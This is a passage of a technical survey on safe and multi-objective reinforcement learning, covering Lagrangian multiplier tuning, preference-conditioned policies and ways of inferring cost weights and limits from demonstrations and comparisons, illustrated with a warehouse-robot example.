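PID did better than the plain update in seven of the eight rows, and ADRC did best in all of them. Even in the best case, the agent was over the limit for 29 per cent of training. Part of this is by design, since the moving target allows violations early on. Tuning also still matters. On the race-car task with PPO, lowering one of ADRC's gains from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70 to 20 per cent.

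Zhang and colleagues compared final policies on a simulated swimming robot. With TRPO, the violation rates were 38 per cent for PID and 12 per cent for ADRC, and ADRC also earned more reward. With PPO, the rates were 28 and 14 per cent, and the rewards were almost equal.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage for PID over the plain update. They tested eight tasks with two cost limits each, ran each of these 16 settings ten times, and averaged costs over the last 5 per cent of training. The plain update exceeded the limit in 4 settings and the PID update in 7. A fixed multiplier, chosen separately for each limit after a sweep of 25 values, also exceeded the limit in 7. In one task, where a point robot drove to goals under a limit of 10, PID had a return of 22.3 and a cost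 of 27.5, while the plain update had a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1.

This is weak evidence against damping, however, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with no derivative term and with $K_P$ equal to $K_I$. When the two gains are equal, the proportional term adds only as much as one extra update to the running total. In the four-legged robot test above, $K_P$ was a hundred times $K_I$. The spread between runs is more worrying. On a button task with a limit of 25, the PID version had a mean cost of 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39, so a substantial share of the ten runs must have exceeded the limit even though the mean was just within it. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one the policy has to meet.

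Tuning is harder with several constraints, because every policy update changes all the costs and each multiplier has to respond to the effects of the others. *LOCU* (2026) tested various PID gains on a task with several constraints, and only a narrow range around $K_I=10^{-3}$ kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

### Learning preferences and policies in parallel

These updates all assume that the agent combines reward and cost in a weighted sum and that there is one right multiplier. Huang and colleagues at DeepMind drop both assumptions. Their framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), treats each cost as another objective. One module learns how to behave under given preferences, and a second learns which preferences lead to behaviour that meets the constraints, scoring them with a fitness function.

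The right fitness function depends on the constraint. If the cost has to equal a target, fitness should drop on both sides of it. If the cost only has to stay below a limit, fitness should drop only above the limit, so that all preferences that keep the cost below it are equally fit. For the warehouse robot with a threshold of 4, every cost weight above 1/3 leads to policy B or C and would get the same top score, so the choice among these weights has to be based on reward.

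Lagrangian relaxation is the special case of LP3 in which the policy module maximises a weighted sum, the preference module keeps a single multiplier $m$, and the fitness is $m\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$. For a fixed policy, the derivative of this fitness with respect to $m$ is $J_C(\pi)-d$, so a gradient step on it is the ordinary multiplier update.

The framework becomes more useful with other choices for the two modules. For the policy, Huang and colleagues use multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO), which never adds the objectives together. It works in two steps. For each objective $i$, it first finds the action distribution $q_i$ that would most improve that objective alone, subject to a limit $\epsilon_i$ on how far $q_i$ may move from the current policy:

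$$\max_{q_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q_i}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\big)\le\epsilon_i.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected future return on objective $i$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The solution makes an action more likely the better it is for that objective:

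$$q_i(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_i(s,a)/\eta_i\big),$$

with a temperature $\eta_i$ that follows from $\epsilon_i$. In the second step, the algorithm fits one new policy to all of the $q_i$ together.

The limits $\epsilon_i$ now express the preferences. An objective with a large $\epsilon_i$ can change the policy a lot at each update, and an objective with $\epsilon_i=0$ has no influence. Because each limit is on the change in behaviour, the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. Multiplying $Q_i$ by ten also multiplies $\eta_i$ by ten and leaves $q_i$ unchanged.

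MO-MPO can also reach outcomes in the concave parts of a Pareto front, which no weighted sum selects. Its policy settles where the effects of the objectives on it balance, and this can happen in a concave part. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on a toy problem with a concave front, and only the MO-MPO version found the best solution that met the constraint. MO-MPO therefore removes one cause of the violations in the previous section, where the agent broke the limit even with the exact Lagrange multiplier.

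The other change is that the preference module can learn a distribution over preferences instead of a single one, together with one policy that takes the preference as input. This suits an engineer who can't name an exact limit in advance and would rather see all the good policies within an acceptable range. After training, the engineer picks a preference from the distribution and runs the policy with it.

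*Set of Policies*, the team's companion web page, shows this for a simulated humanoid. In the first task, the humanoid had to run while keeping the size of its actions below 3 per time step. At the 5 per cent quantile of the learned distribution, it ran fast and flailed its arms. At the 75 per cent quantile, it ran in the same style but more slowly and with more control. In the second task, it had to walk while keeping its action cost below 1.5 per time step and earning a reward of more than 400 per episode for moving left. When the team raised the preference for moving left from the 20 per cent quantile to the 90 per cent quantile and kept the others fixed, the gait changed smoothly from forwards to diagonal to sideways.

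So the user can postpone the choice and base it on the behaviour they see. But the same quantile can produce different behaviour in different training runs. Walking gaits looked alike across runs, but running styles differed, so a user who retrains the running agent has to look again before choosing. Kim and colleagues later used LP3 as a baseline in their experiments, which a later section covers.

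### A second agent that picks the weight

In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, Filippini (2026) presents MAMO, a system in which an upper reinforcement-learning agent chooses the weights and a lower one learns the task with those weights fixed. After the upper agent sets the weights, the lower agent trains for 15,000 iterations. The upper agent then observes the average cost and average violation, receives its reward, and sets the next weights. Its reward is zero if the violation is above the tolerance, and otherwise favours lower cost.

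The test problem comes from edge computing, where small servers near the user handle requests that would otherwise travel to a data centre. The lower agent decides how many copies of a program to keep running, up to ten. Too few copies lead to rejected requests, and too many waste money. The tolerance for rejections was 5 per cent. The upper agent started with a weight of 0.99 on avoiding rejections and lowered it to between 0.8 and 0.9. In a representative run at 0.85 with a noisy workload, rejections stayed below the tolerance, and the running cost was slightly higher than it would be for an optimiser with perfect knowledge of the workload.

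The experiment covers one program and a workload that rises and falls in a regular wave, and it enforces the tolerance only on average over a time window. Filippini has not yet compared MAMO with multiplier updates or with other ways of searching for weights. The comparison matters because MAMO makes inefficient use of its evidence. A multiplier update corrects the weight after every batch of episodes, in proportion to the size of the excess, whereas MAMO needs a whole training phase for each weight and gives the same zero reward for a narrow miss as for a bad one. MAMO's advantage is that the upper agent doesn't need access to the lower agent's internals, so it can work with any learning algorithm.

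### Weights that change with the situation

MAMO fixes one weight for a whole training phase, and a standard multiplier is a single number for all situations. For the warehouse robot, a penalty high enough for a crowded aisle makes it too cautious on an empty floor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that when constraints must hold in every state, penalising the total violation with one multiplier tends to produce a policy that is too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. The natural remedy is a separate multiplier $m(x)$ for each state $x$. Since there may be infinitely many states, a neural network has to supply the values.

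Such a network makes the oscillation worse. A correction for one state spills over to its neighbours, so safe places near a hazard can pick up a heavy penalty. As the policy improves, the agent also stops visiting the hazard, and the network may forget the penalty it had learned there. Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. (Stooke and colleagues had noted that a penalty of this kind adds friction in much the same way as their proportional term.) They also compute a target value for each state,

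$$m_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(0,\;m(x)+\rho\,F(x)\big),$$

and train the network to match it. Here $F(x)$ is positive if the current policy, starting from $x$, will break the constraint at some point, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. Ordinary methods adjust the network's parameters directly, and this distorts the size of the correction that each state receives. Under standard assumptions the new method provably converges to the right multipliers, and in the team's experiments it had a better balance of safety and return than earlier methods.

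### Switching weights during an episode

If the best weight depends on the situation, one approach is to train a single preference-conditioned policy, find out which weights are safe, and switch between them as conditions change. Al Ozaibi and colleagues argue that this can break the limit even if every weight is safe when used alone.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two weightings, one favouring speed and the other caution, and each keeps the expected cost over a whole shift below 4. Under the fast weighting, the robot takes the wide aisles, where speed does little harm. Under the cautious one, it drives slowly through a narrow aisle as a short cut. If the owner switches from cautious to fast while the robot is halfway down the narrow aisle, the measured cost of the fast weighting can't be used to predict what will happen, because the robot has rarely or never driven fast there. A constraint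 on expected cost covers the states that a policy usually reaches from its normal starting points, and switching puts the policy in other states.

An engineer who keeps only the weights that are safe for a whole episode has the opposite problem, because this throws out some weights that are dangerous near obstacles but good in open space.

Al Ozaibi and colleagues therefore train the switching itself. Every five steps, their agent's high-level policy observes the state and draws a vector of weights $z$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each objective, from a learned distribution. A low-level policy then uses those weights to act for the next five steps. The low-level policy is not given the task or the limit, and acts only to maximise the weighted sum it receives.

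For each state $s$ and weight vector $z$, the high level predicts the future return on every objective and combines the predictions into a score,

$$J_m(s,z)=w_{\text{task}}\cdot\psi_r(s,z)-m\,\big(\psi_c(s,z)-b\big),$$

where $\psi_r$ and $\psi_c$ are the predicted task returns and cost, $w_{\text{task}}$ holds the weights of the real task, $b$ is the limit and $m$ is a multiplier with a PID update. Training also rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. With an entropy coefficient α, the best distribution is

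$$\omega(z|s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(J_m(s,z)/\alpha\big).$$

In open space, most weightings lead to similar scores, so the distribution stays broad. Near an obstacle, the multiplier lowers the scores of weightings that lead to collisions, and the distribution narrows. It narrows more sharply when the coefficient α is smaller. A weighting that scores 4 lower than another is about 0.14 times as likely when α is 2, but only about two billionths as likely when α is 0.2.

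Training both levels at once is unstable because the effect of each weight vector changes as the low level learns. The team therefore trains in three stages. They first train the low level alone with random weights, then train both levels together without any constraint. Finally, they freeze the low level, switch on the constraint, and update only the high level and the multiplier.

The test environment is a corridor with slow-moving obstacles in the middle. The agent earns 100 for each goal it reaches, and the goals alternate between the two ends. It may have at most two collisions per episode of 1,000 steps. During the first two stages, collisions often spiked well above the limit. In the third stage, they fell and stabilised below it, while the task return dropped but did not collapse. With α at 2, the distribution over weights stayed broader than with α at 0.2, and the agent still met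 the limit. Before an obstacle, the high level concentrated on weightings that emphasise avoiding collisions, and it became less concentrated afterwards.

The method addresses the switching problem by measuring cost in episodes where the weights change, so the training data includes the states that the agent reaches by switching. This protection covers only switches that the high level makes itself. If a user overrode it and set a weight by hand halfway along the corridor, the training would provide no assurance about the resulting cost.

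The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes from three training runs in one environment, without a comparison against a policy that keeps its weights fixed. Only reaching goals counted in $w_{\text{task}}$, so the broad distribution shows that many weightings serve one task, and the experiment doesn't test users with different preferences. Al Ozaibi and colleagues add that the high level may partly act as a corrective controller, continually steering the agent out of trouble instead of choosing a trade-off and keeping to it. They don't yet have a formal definition of a safe trade-off when the weights can change over time, and they plan to measure how long a weighting can stay in force before the high level has to step in.

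## Inferring unknown weights and limits from examples and comparisons

The methods in the previous section correct a weight by measuring how far the cost is from a known threshold. If the user can't state a threshold, the weight has to be inferred from examples of good behaviour that the user picks out, or from the user's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Both kinds of evidence leave some uncertainty about the weights.

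### From demonstrations to weights

Lin and colleagues' method, Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), first trains a preference-conditioned policy on recordings of many different behaviours. At deployment, a user supplies a few demonstrations, and PDOA looks for the weights under which the trained policy would most likely have produced them, without changing the policy itself.

Two existing algorithms can do the training. MODF trains a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. MODF also learns value functions that predict the future return on each objective. Its training favours actions with a high weighted value and penalises departures from the recorded actions. MORvS learns to reproduce the recorded action, given the weights and the returns achieved over the rest of the recording, and uses no value functions.

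Each demonstration consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, the next state $s'_i$ and the rewards $r_i$ received. By Bayes' rule, the probability of weights $w$ after $M$ demonstrations is

$$P(w\,|\,\text{demonstrations})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{M}P_w(s_i)\;\pi(a_i|s_i,w)\;\hat P_w(s'_i,r_i|s_i,a_i).$$

The factors after the prior $P(w)$ are the probability of being in that state under weights $w$, of taking that action, and of seeing that outcome. (The real environment doesn't depend on the weights, but an estimate of it from recordings made under $w$ can.)

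Suppose the warehouse robot's policy slows down at a crowded junction with probability 0.9 under a cost weight of 0.4, and with probability 0.4 under a cost weight of 0.2. Three demonstrations of slowing down then multiply the odds in favour of the 0.4 weight over the 0.2 weight by $(0.9/0.4)^3$, or about 11. But cost weights of 0.35 and 0.45 both lead to policy B, so demonstrations of B cannot distinguish between them, however many there are.

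### The prediction-error score and the adaptation loss

The trained policy supplies the probability of each action. The other two factors would require a model of the environment and of the states that each policy visits. PDOA replaces the logarithm of their product with a score based on the value functions' prediction error:

$$-\kappa\,e_i(w)^2,\qquad e_i(w)^2=\big\|Q(s_i,a_i,w)-\big(r_i+\gamma V(s'_i,w)\big)\big\|^2.$$

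Here $Q$ predicts the returns from taking the action, $V$ predicts the returns from the next state onwards, and κ sets the strength of the score. If the predictions are accurate, $Q$ matches the rewards received plus the discounted $V$. The error tends to be small for transitions like those recorded under weights $w$ and large for unfamiliar ones.

PDOA then approximates the distribution over weights by a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviations σ. It fits the Gaussian by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian distribution, which leads to the adaptation loss:

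$$\mathcal{L}(\mu,\sigma)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\log\pi(a_i|s_i,w)-\kappa\,e_i(w)^2\big)+\frac{\log P(w)}{M}\Big]-\frac{H(\mu,\sigma)}{M}+\eta\,\big(\|\mu\|_1-1\big)^2.$$

Its terms work as follows:

- The action term $\log\pi(a_i|s_i,w)$ favours weights under which the policy would take the demonstrated actions.
- The prediction-error term favours weights under which the demonstrated states and outcomes look familiar.
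- The prior $\log P(w)$ favours weights that were common in the training data. It is itself a Gaussian, fitted to the weights of the recordings.
- The entropy $H$ favours a wide distribution. Without it, the Gaussian would shrink towards a single point.
- The last term keeps the sum of the mean weights close to one.

The prior and the entropy are scaled by $1/M$, so they have less influence as demonstrations accumulate, and the Gaussian narrows around the weights that best fit the demonstrations.

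The fit starts from the prior and takes 1,000 gradient steps, each using 64 weight vectors drawn from the current Gaussian. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also infers weights from a demonstration by gradient descent, but starts from several initial guesses, including equal weights, which reduces the risk of settling on a poor local solution. PDOA rescales the Gaussian's mean to sum to one and feeds it to the policy when there are no constraints; otherwise, it uses the Gaussian's width to raise the cost weight above the mean (see the next section).

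### Assigning cost weights to recordings

PDOA treats each cost as another objective whose weight it infers, so the user's threshold affects the result only through how much caution the demonstrations show.

Training a preference-conditioned policy requires a weight vector for each recording, including a weight on cost, and the recordings don't come with one. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate it from the outcome. For a trajectory with total rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$ and total costs $C_1,\dots,C_K$, they form the vector

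$$U=\big[R_1,\dots,R_N,\;C_1^{\max}-C_1,\dots,C_K^{\max}-C_K\big]$$

and divide it by its sum, where $C_k^{\max}$ is the highest total of cost $k$ in the data. A recording with high reward and high cost thus gets a low cost weight. For the warehouse robot, whose highest cost is 8, the rule gives these values:

| Policy | Reward | 8 minus cost | Assigned cost weight | Cost weights that select the policy |
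|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | Below 1/3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7/12 | Above 1/2 |

The assigned weights fit the true ranges here, although B's is right at the edge. The rule is meant to approximate the direction perpendicular to the Pareto front at a given point, which is the direction of the weights that select that point. The rule's direction matches the perpendicular on a front shaped like a quarter-circle around the origin, but the two can differ widely on other fronts. If the owner counted ten points per delivery instead of one, the rule would lower B's cost weight to $4/84$, or about 0.05, while the cost weights that actually select B would rise to between 0.83 and 0.91.

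This matters less for MORvS, which uses the weights only as labels for styles of behaviour. Any consistent labelling would work, as long as the demonstrations are matched against the same labels. MODF uses the weights as labels too, but it also multiplies the predicted returns by them to decide which actions are good. With badly scaled rewards, these two uses would favour different behaviours.

### How well PDOA recovered the weights

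Lin and colleagues tested the unconstrained version on D4MORL, a collection of recordings from five simulated robots with two objectives each. Three trade speed against energy use, one trades speed along one axis against speed along another, and one trades running against jumping. The collection includes expert recordings and "amateur" ones with added noise. They tried target weights at intervals of 0.01 and gave PDOA 128 transitions for each target, drawn at random from the two expert trajectories with the closest weights. They ran each resulting policy for five episodes and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

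The estimated weights were close to the true ones, especially with MODF. On the amateur data, the algorithms' average utility and hypervolume with estimated weights matched their results with the true weights. Results on the expert data were similar.

Neither of the two rival methods received the true weights. One imitated the training data and then fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations. Its policies stayed close to the original imitation whatever the target was, which suggests that 128 transitions are enough to choose a policy from an existing range but too few to retrain one. The other, Prompt-MODT, gives the demonstrations as a prompt to a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) and treats each band of weights 0.05 wide as a separate task. It also produced a narrow Pareto front. Lin and colleagues explain that narrow bands leave too little data for each task, while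 wide ones mix different behaviours together.

### Few or unrepresentative demonstrations

PDOA needs little data. With only 16 transitions, its policies were still diverse and, on the safety tasks, fairly safe. More transitions increased utility on the multi-objective tasks and reward on the safety tasks.

These transitions were well chosen, though. In the multi-objective tests, they came from the same expert policies that supplied the recordings, and in the safety tests, from the highest-reward trajectories among those that met the threshold. Making that selection requires knowing the threshold and the rewards, and a real user may pick recordings that are safe but needlessly slow, or fast but slightly over the limit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that constructing demonstrations may still require human expertise.

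Demonstrations can also be uninformative. If the warehouse owner only provides recordings from an empty floor, where the robot drives the same way under every weighting, the action term is flat and the estimate depends only on the prior. The prior reflects the average recording in the training data, so the estimated cost weight moves towards that average, which may be well below the owner's true weight.

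PDOA assumes a single target, which is a problem when demonstrations come from several people, because one Gaussian can't represent two groups of users with different weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses demonstrations from experts with different objectives to infer both the constraints they share and each expert's own preferences. This suits a warehouse in which every driver must respect the same collision limit but some care more about speed.

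The prediction-error score treats a squared error as the logarithm of a probability, which assumes Gaussian errors with a variance of $1/(2\kappa)$. Lin and colleagues set κ to 0.01, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 in units of return. Doubling κ would double the influence of the score and could narrow the fitted distribution without any new evidence. The error can also be large for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences, such as noisy rewards or a value function trained on little data for some weights.

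The action term isn't an exact likelihood either when the policy is a diffusion model. The model's action probabilities are intractable, so PDOA uses the error in reconstructing a demonstrated action from a noisy copy. The product in Bayes' rule also treats the demonstrations as independent. This would make the Gaussian too narrow, because 128 transitions from two trajectories probably contain much less information than 128 unrelated ones.

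Lin and colleagues checked both scores by calculating them for closely spaced candidate weights. The highest values lay near the true weights, and on the constrained tasks the best cost weight fell as they relaxed the threshold. This is good evidence that the distribution peaks in the right place, but it doesn't establish that the width is right, and the correction for constraints depends on the width.

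### Comparisons when the objectives are known

Choosing between two behaviours is easier than finding or producing a good one. If the engineer already measures every objective, each choice also gives direct information about the weights. Suppose the warehouse owner judges policies by a weighted sum of deliveries and bumps. If the owner prefers B to A, avoiding 4 bumps is worth more to them than 2 deliveries, so the cost weight is above 1/3. If they also prefer B to C, the cost weight is below 1/2. These two answers are enough to choose the right policy, although the exact weight is still unknown.

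In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) model a more general utility function than a weighted sum, using a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function along with its uncertainty. Asking users to rank or group outcomes worked better than asking about pairs, and users liked ranking best. Telling the model that more of any objective is better also improved the estimates. They demonstrated the approach on traffic regulation with the city of Amsterdam. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask users to compare policies and allow comparisons with policies outside the set on offer, so the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of policies.

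An owner with a hidden limit of 4 also prefers B to A and B to C, and a cost weight of 0.4 explains both answers. But if deliveries count for more or less, the limit stays the same and the cost weight needed to reproduce it changes. The inferred weight therefore reproduces the limit only for the rewards and policies available when the owner answered. The same applies to weights inferred from demonstrations.

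### Comparisons when the objectives are unknown

Sometimes the engineer can name an objective, such as comfort in a car, but has no reward signal for it. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn all the reward signals from comparisons. They show a teacher two short stretches of behaviour together with a weight vector, such as 70 per cent speed and 30 per cent safety, and the teacher says which stretch is better under those weights.

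A neural network predicts a reward vector $\hat r$ for each step. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, turns the predictions into the probability that the teacher chooses stretch 1 over stretch 0:

$$P(1\succ 0\,|\,w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(w^{\top}\hat R_0-w^{\top}\hat R_1\big)},$$

where $\hat R_0$ and $\hat R_1$ are the discounted sums of predicted rewards. The greater the weighted difference, the more predictable the choice. Training adjusts the network to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. An ordinary multi-objective algorithm then learns a preference-conditioned policy from the predicted rewards. Each round of feedback covers 300 pairs under 10 weightings, which is 3,000 answers.

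Mu and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent teacher who can answer for any weights gives enough information to recover an entire convex Pareto front. For non-convex fronts, asking about one objective at a time is enough, because the answers show whether one policy dominates another. The proof for the convex case needs long segments of behaviour, about 530 steps by their formula when the discount factor is 0.99 and returns differ by at least the largest possible one-step reward. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps, so the evidence for their results comes more from testing than from the theorem.

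Those results are good. The team compared their method with the same learning algorithm using the true rewards, over five random seeds:

| Task | Average utility | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | Similar | Similar |
| Choosing fruit with six nutrients | Similar | Higher |
| Gathering gold and gems | Near the optimum | Lower |
| Managing an energy store | Higher | Similar |
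| Driving on a three-lane highway | Higher | Higher |

The advantage over an algorithm that has the true rewards is odd, because the simulated teacher calculated its answers from those same rewards and so provided no extra information. Mu and colleagues suggest that, on the highway, the true rewards led the agent to drive aggressively early in training and that it then had to recover from the collisions, whereas learned rewards gave steadier progress.

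The highway test treated collisions as one of the weighted objectives and set no limit on them, so there are no violation figures. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, but a person might find it hard to judge a lane change with a weight of exactly 30 per cent on safety. The method learns a model of the objectives but doesn't infer anyone's weights, so the user still has to choose the trade-off after training.

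### What comparisons can't identify

The teacher would find it easier to see two behaviours and say which is better, without giving any weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such answers reveal. It allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The last applies when each behaviour is better on some objective. Answers of this kind contain information about where objectives conflict, but standard practice discards them as errors.

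Their model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Let $\Delta_i$ be the first behaviour's advantage on objective $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average advantage. The scores are

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\Delta_i,\qquad -\tfrac12\sum_i\Delta_i,\qquad \alpha,\qquad g\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}+\beta$$

for "first", "second", "equal" and "can't compare" respectively. The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $g$ sets their sensitivity to conflict. Compared with policy B, A has an advantage of 2 in deliveries and of −4 in safety. With $g=0.5$, α = 0.1 and β = 0, the owner says "can't compare" with probability 0.67, chooses B with probability 0.22, calls them equal with probability 0.09 and chooses A with probability 0.03.

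Enough varied comparisons can identify the sum of the objectives exactly, but not the individual objectives. If there are two objectives, the comparisons can identify them except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers.

This is because the scores depend only on the sum and the spread of the advantages. Suppose the objectives are safety, speed and quietness, and the first behaviour is better by 3 on safety and equal on the others. The advantages (3, 0, 0) have the same sum and spread as (−1, 2, 2). If an algorithm transforms every comparison in this way, all the predicted answers stay the same. So a learned "safety" objective could show a loss of safety where the true one shows a gain, and a policy that kept the learned objective within a limit could be dangerous.

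Drago and colleagues also show that the best policy for the sum of the objectives can always be recovered. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, policies for nearly equal weights are guaranteed to be on the true Pareto front, but the guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. If all the weight is on one objective, as it might be for a very cautious user, their bound allows another policy to be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. With more than three objectives, the guarantees become vacuous.

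More data doesn't remove this ambiguity, and the model is also hard to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with sensible behaviour for all four answers has a convex loss, so an algorithm can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best. One part of their error bound for such a solution shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other part doesn't shrink and is proportional to how often people answer "can't compare". For two objectives, they provide a procedure that finds the best solution.

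These results apply to objectives that have to be learned. If deliveries and bumps are measured, as in Zintgraf and colleagues' setting, the signals are fixed and comparisons can identify their weights. Mu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity differently, by stating the weights with each question, but Drago and colleagues object that this burdens the teacher with putting numbers on the objectives. A third solution is to ask about safety separately.

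### Learning the cost and its limit

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ask people about safety separately from task reward. Their method, PbCRL, assumes that the task reward is known but the cost and its threshold are not. For each pair of trajectories, a person says which is safer and labels each one as safe or unsafe. PbCRL learns a cost function $\hat c$ whose total $\hat C$ should be at most zero for safe trajectories and above zero for unsafe ones. A standard multiplier method then enforces zero as the threshold. Unlike an inferred weight, a learned limit would still apply if the value of deliveries changed.

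The Bradley–Terry model is a natural choice for learning $\hat C$, but it mainly learns the order of the trajectories, whereas the constraint limits their average cost. Suppose the limit is 4 and the warehouse robot has nine shifts with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 40, so the average of 5.8 violates the constraint. A model that estimates the bad shift's cost as 10 still ranks and classifies all ten shifts correctly, but its average is 2.8, which is within the limit. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that such errors are common because real costs often have a heavy tail, since one collision tends to lead to others.

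PbCRL therefore adds a "dead zone". The usual loss for an unsafe trajectory is $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$, where σ is the logistic function. PbCRL uses $-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$, which pushes the predicted cost $\hat C$ of unsafe trajectories beyond a margin δ instead of just above zero. For a trajectory with $\hat C=1$ and a margin of 1, the size of the loss gradient with respect to $\hat C$ increases from 0.27 to 0.5. Another loss term encourages variation in the predicted costs, to give the policy a clearer signal.

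The table gives the average cost, with the return in brackets, on six simulated tasks. The first column of results is for an agent that has the true costs. RLSF is an earlier method that learns whether each step is safe.

| Task (limit) | True costs | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.82 (2,619) | 4.66 (2,367) | 5.58 (2,494) | 3.26 (2,084) |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.88 (3,057) | 4.62 (2,659) | 4.91 (2,807) | 3.66 (2,415) |
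| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 (5,876) | 4.85 (5,247) | 5.89 (5,948) | 4.05 (4,816) |
| Goal (20) | 20.70 (23.50) | 18.50 (23.41) | 26.97 (24.26) | 8.20 (5.78) |
| Push (35) | 36.17 (4.77) | 34.86 (3.20) | 41.85 (4.09) | 20.05 (1.07) |
| Button (40) | 38.25 (8.96) | 37.51 (8.73) | 50.78 (9.01) | 4.26 (−2.01) |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. The plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded it on five, by between 12 and 35 per cent. RLSF overestimated costs and lost most of the return on the last three tasks. Compared with the return of the agent that had the true costs, PbCRL's was 33 per cent lower on Push, 10 to 13 per cent lower on the three running tasks, and less than 3 per cent lower on Goal and Button. When every task had a limit of 20, PbCRL exceeded it on two, with costs of 20.25 and 20.66.

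These are averages over five runs. On Button, PbCRL's average cost was 2.49 below the limit with a standard deviation of 5.65, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Accuracy in labelling trajectories was also a poor guide to safety on Button. The plain model classified 82 per cent of trajectories correctly and PbCRL 80 per cent, but the plain model's policy exceeded the limit by 27 per cent.

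Much depends on the size of the margin:

| Margin δ | Cost on Goal (limit 20) | Return on Goal | Cost on Push (limit 35) | Return on Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

Li, Ruan and Geng prove that a margin makes the tail of the learned costs heavier, but not that it makes the tail accurate. A margin of 1 gave the best match to the true cost distribution, but an engineer outside a simulator wouldn't know that distribution. PbCRL adjusts the margin during policy training so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. In the warehouse example, however, both versions of the bad shift give the same share, one in ten, although only one of them reveals the violation. Error-free labels show how the costs rank and whether each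 is over the limit, but not by how much.

PbCRL also needs many labels. It used 20,000 queries per task, 2,000 of them during policy training, and a program answered them from the true costs. Without the queries during policy training, the cost exceeded the limit on both tasks tested, at 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push. On Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 with perfect labels to 36.8 with 10 per cent wrong and 82.8 with 30 per cent wrong. The plain model's distance was 42.7 with perfect labels, and its policy exceeded the limit by 35 per cent. With 30 per cent wrong labels, the plain model's distance was 79.6, slightly better than PbCRL's.

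PbCRL also relies on people judging safety separately from everything else. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes this as unrealistic and studies comparisons that reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. A driver who prefers one trip to another may have felt safer, arrived sooner or both, and the preference alone isn't enough to tell which.

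## Estimating the cost weight conservatively

With a single cost, underestimating the cost weight can break the limit, while overestimating it only reduces reward. In PDOA, which infers weights from demonstrations, Lin and colleagues therefore raise the estimated cost weight by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Other methods instead build in caution by tightening the threshold or penalising the square of the excess cost.

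### Averaging the upper part of the distribution

PDOA fits a Gaussian to the demonstrations, which gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For an ordinary objective, PDOA uses the mean. For a cost, it uses

$$b=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}.$$

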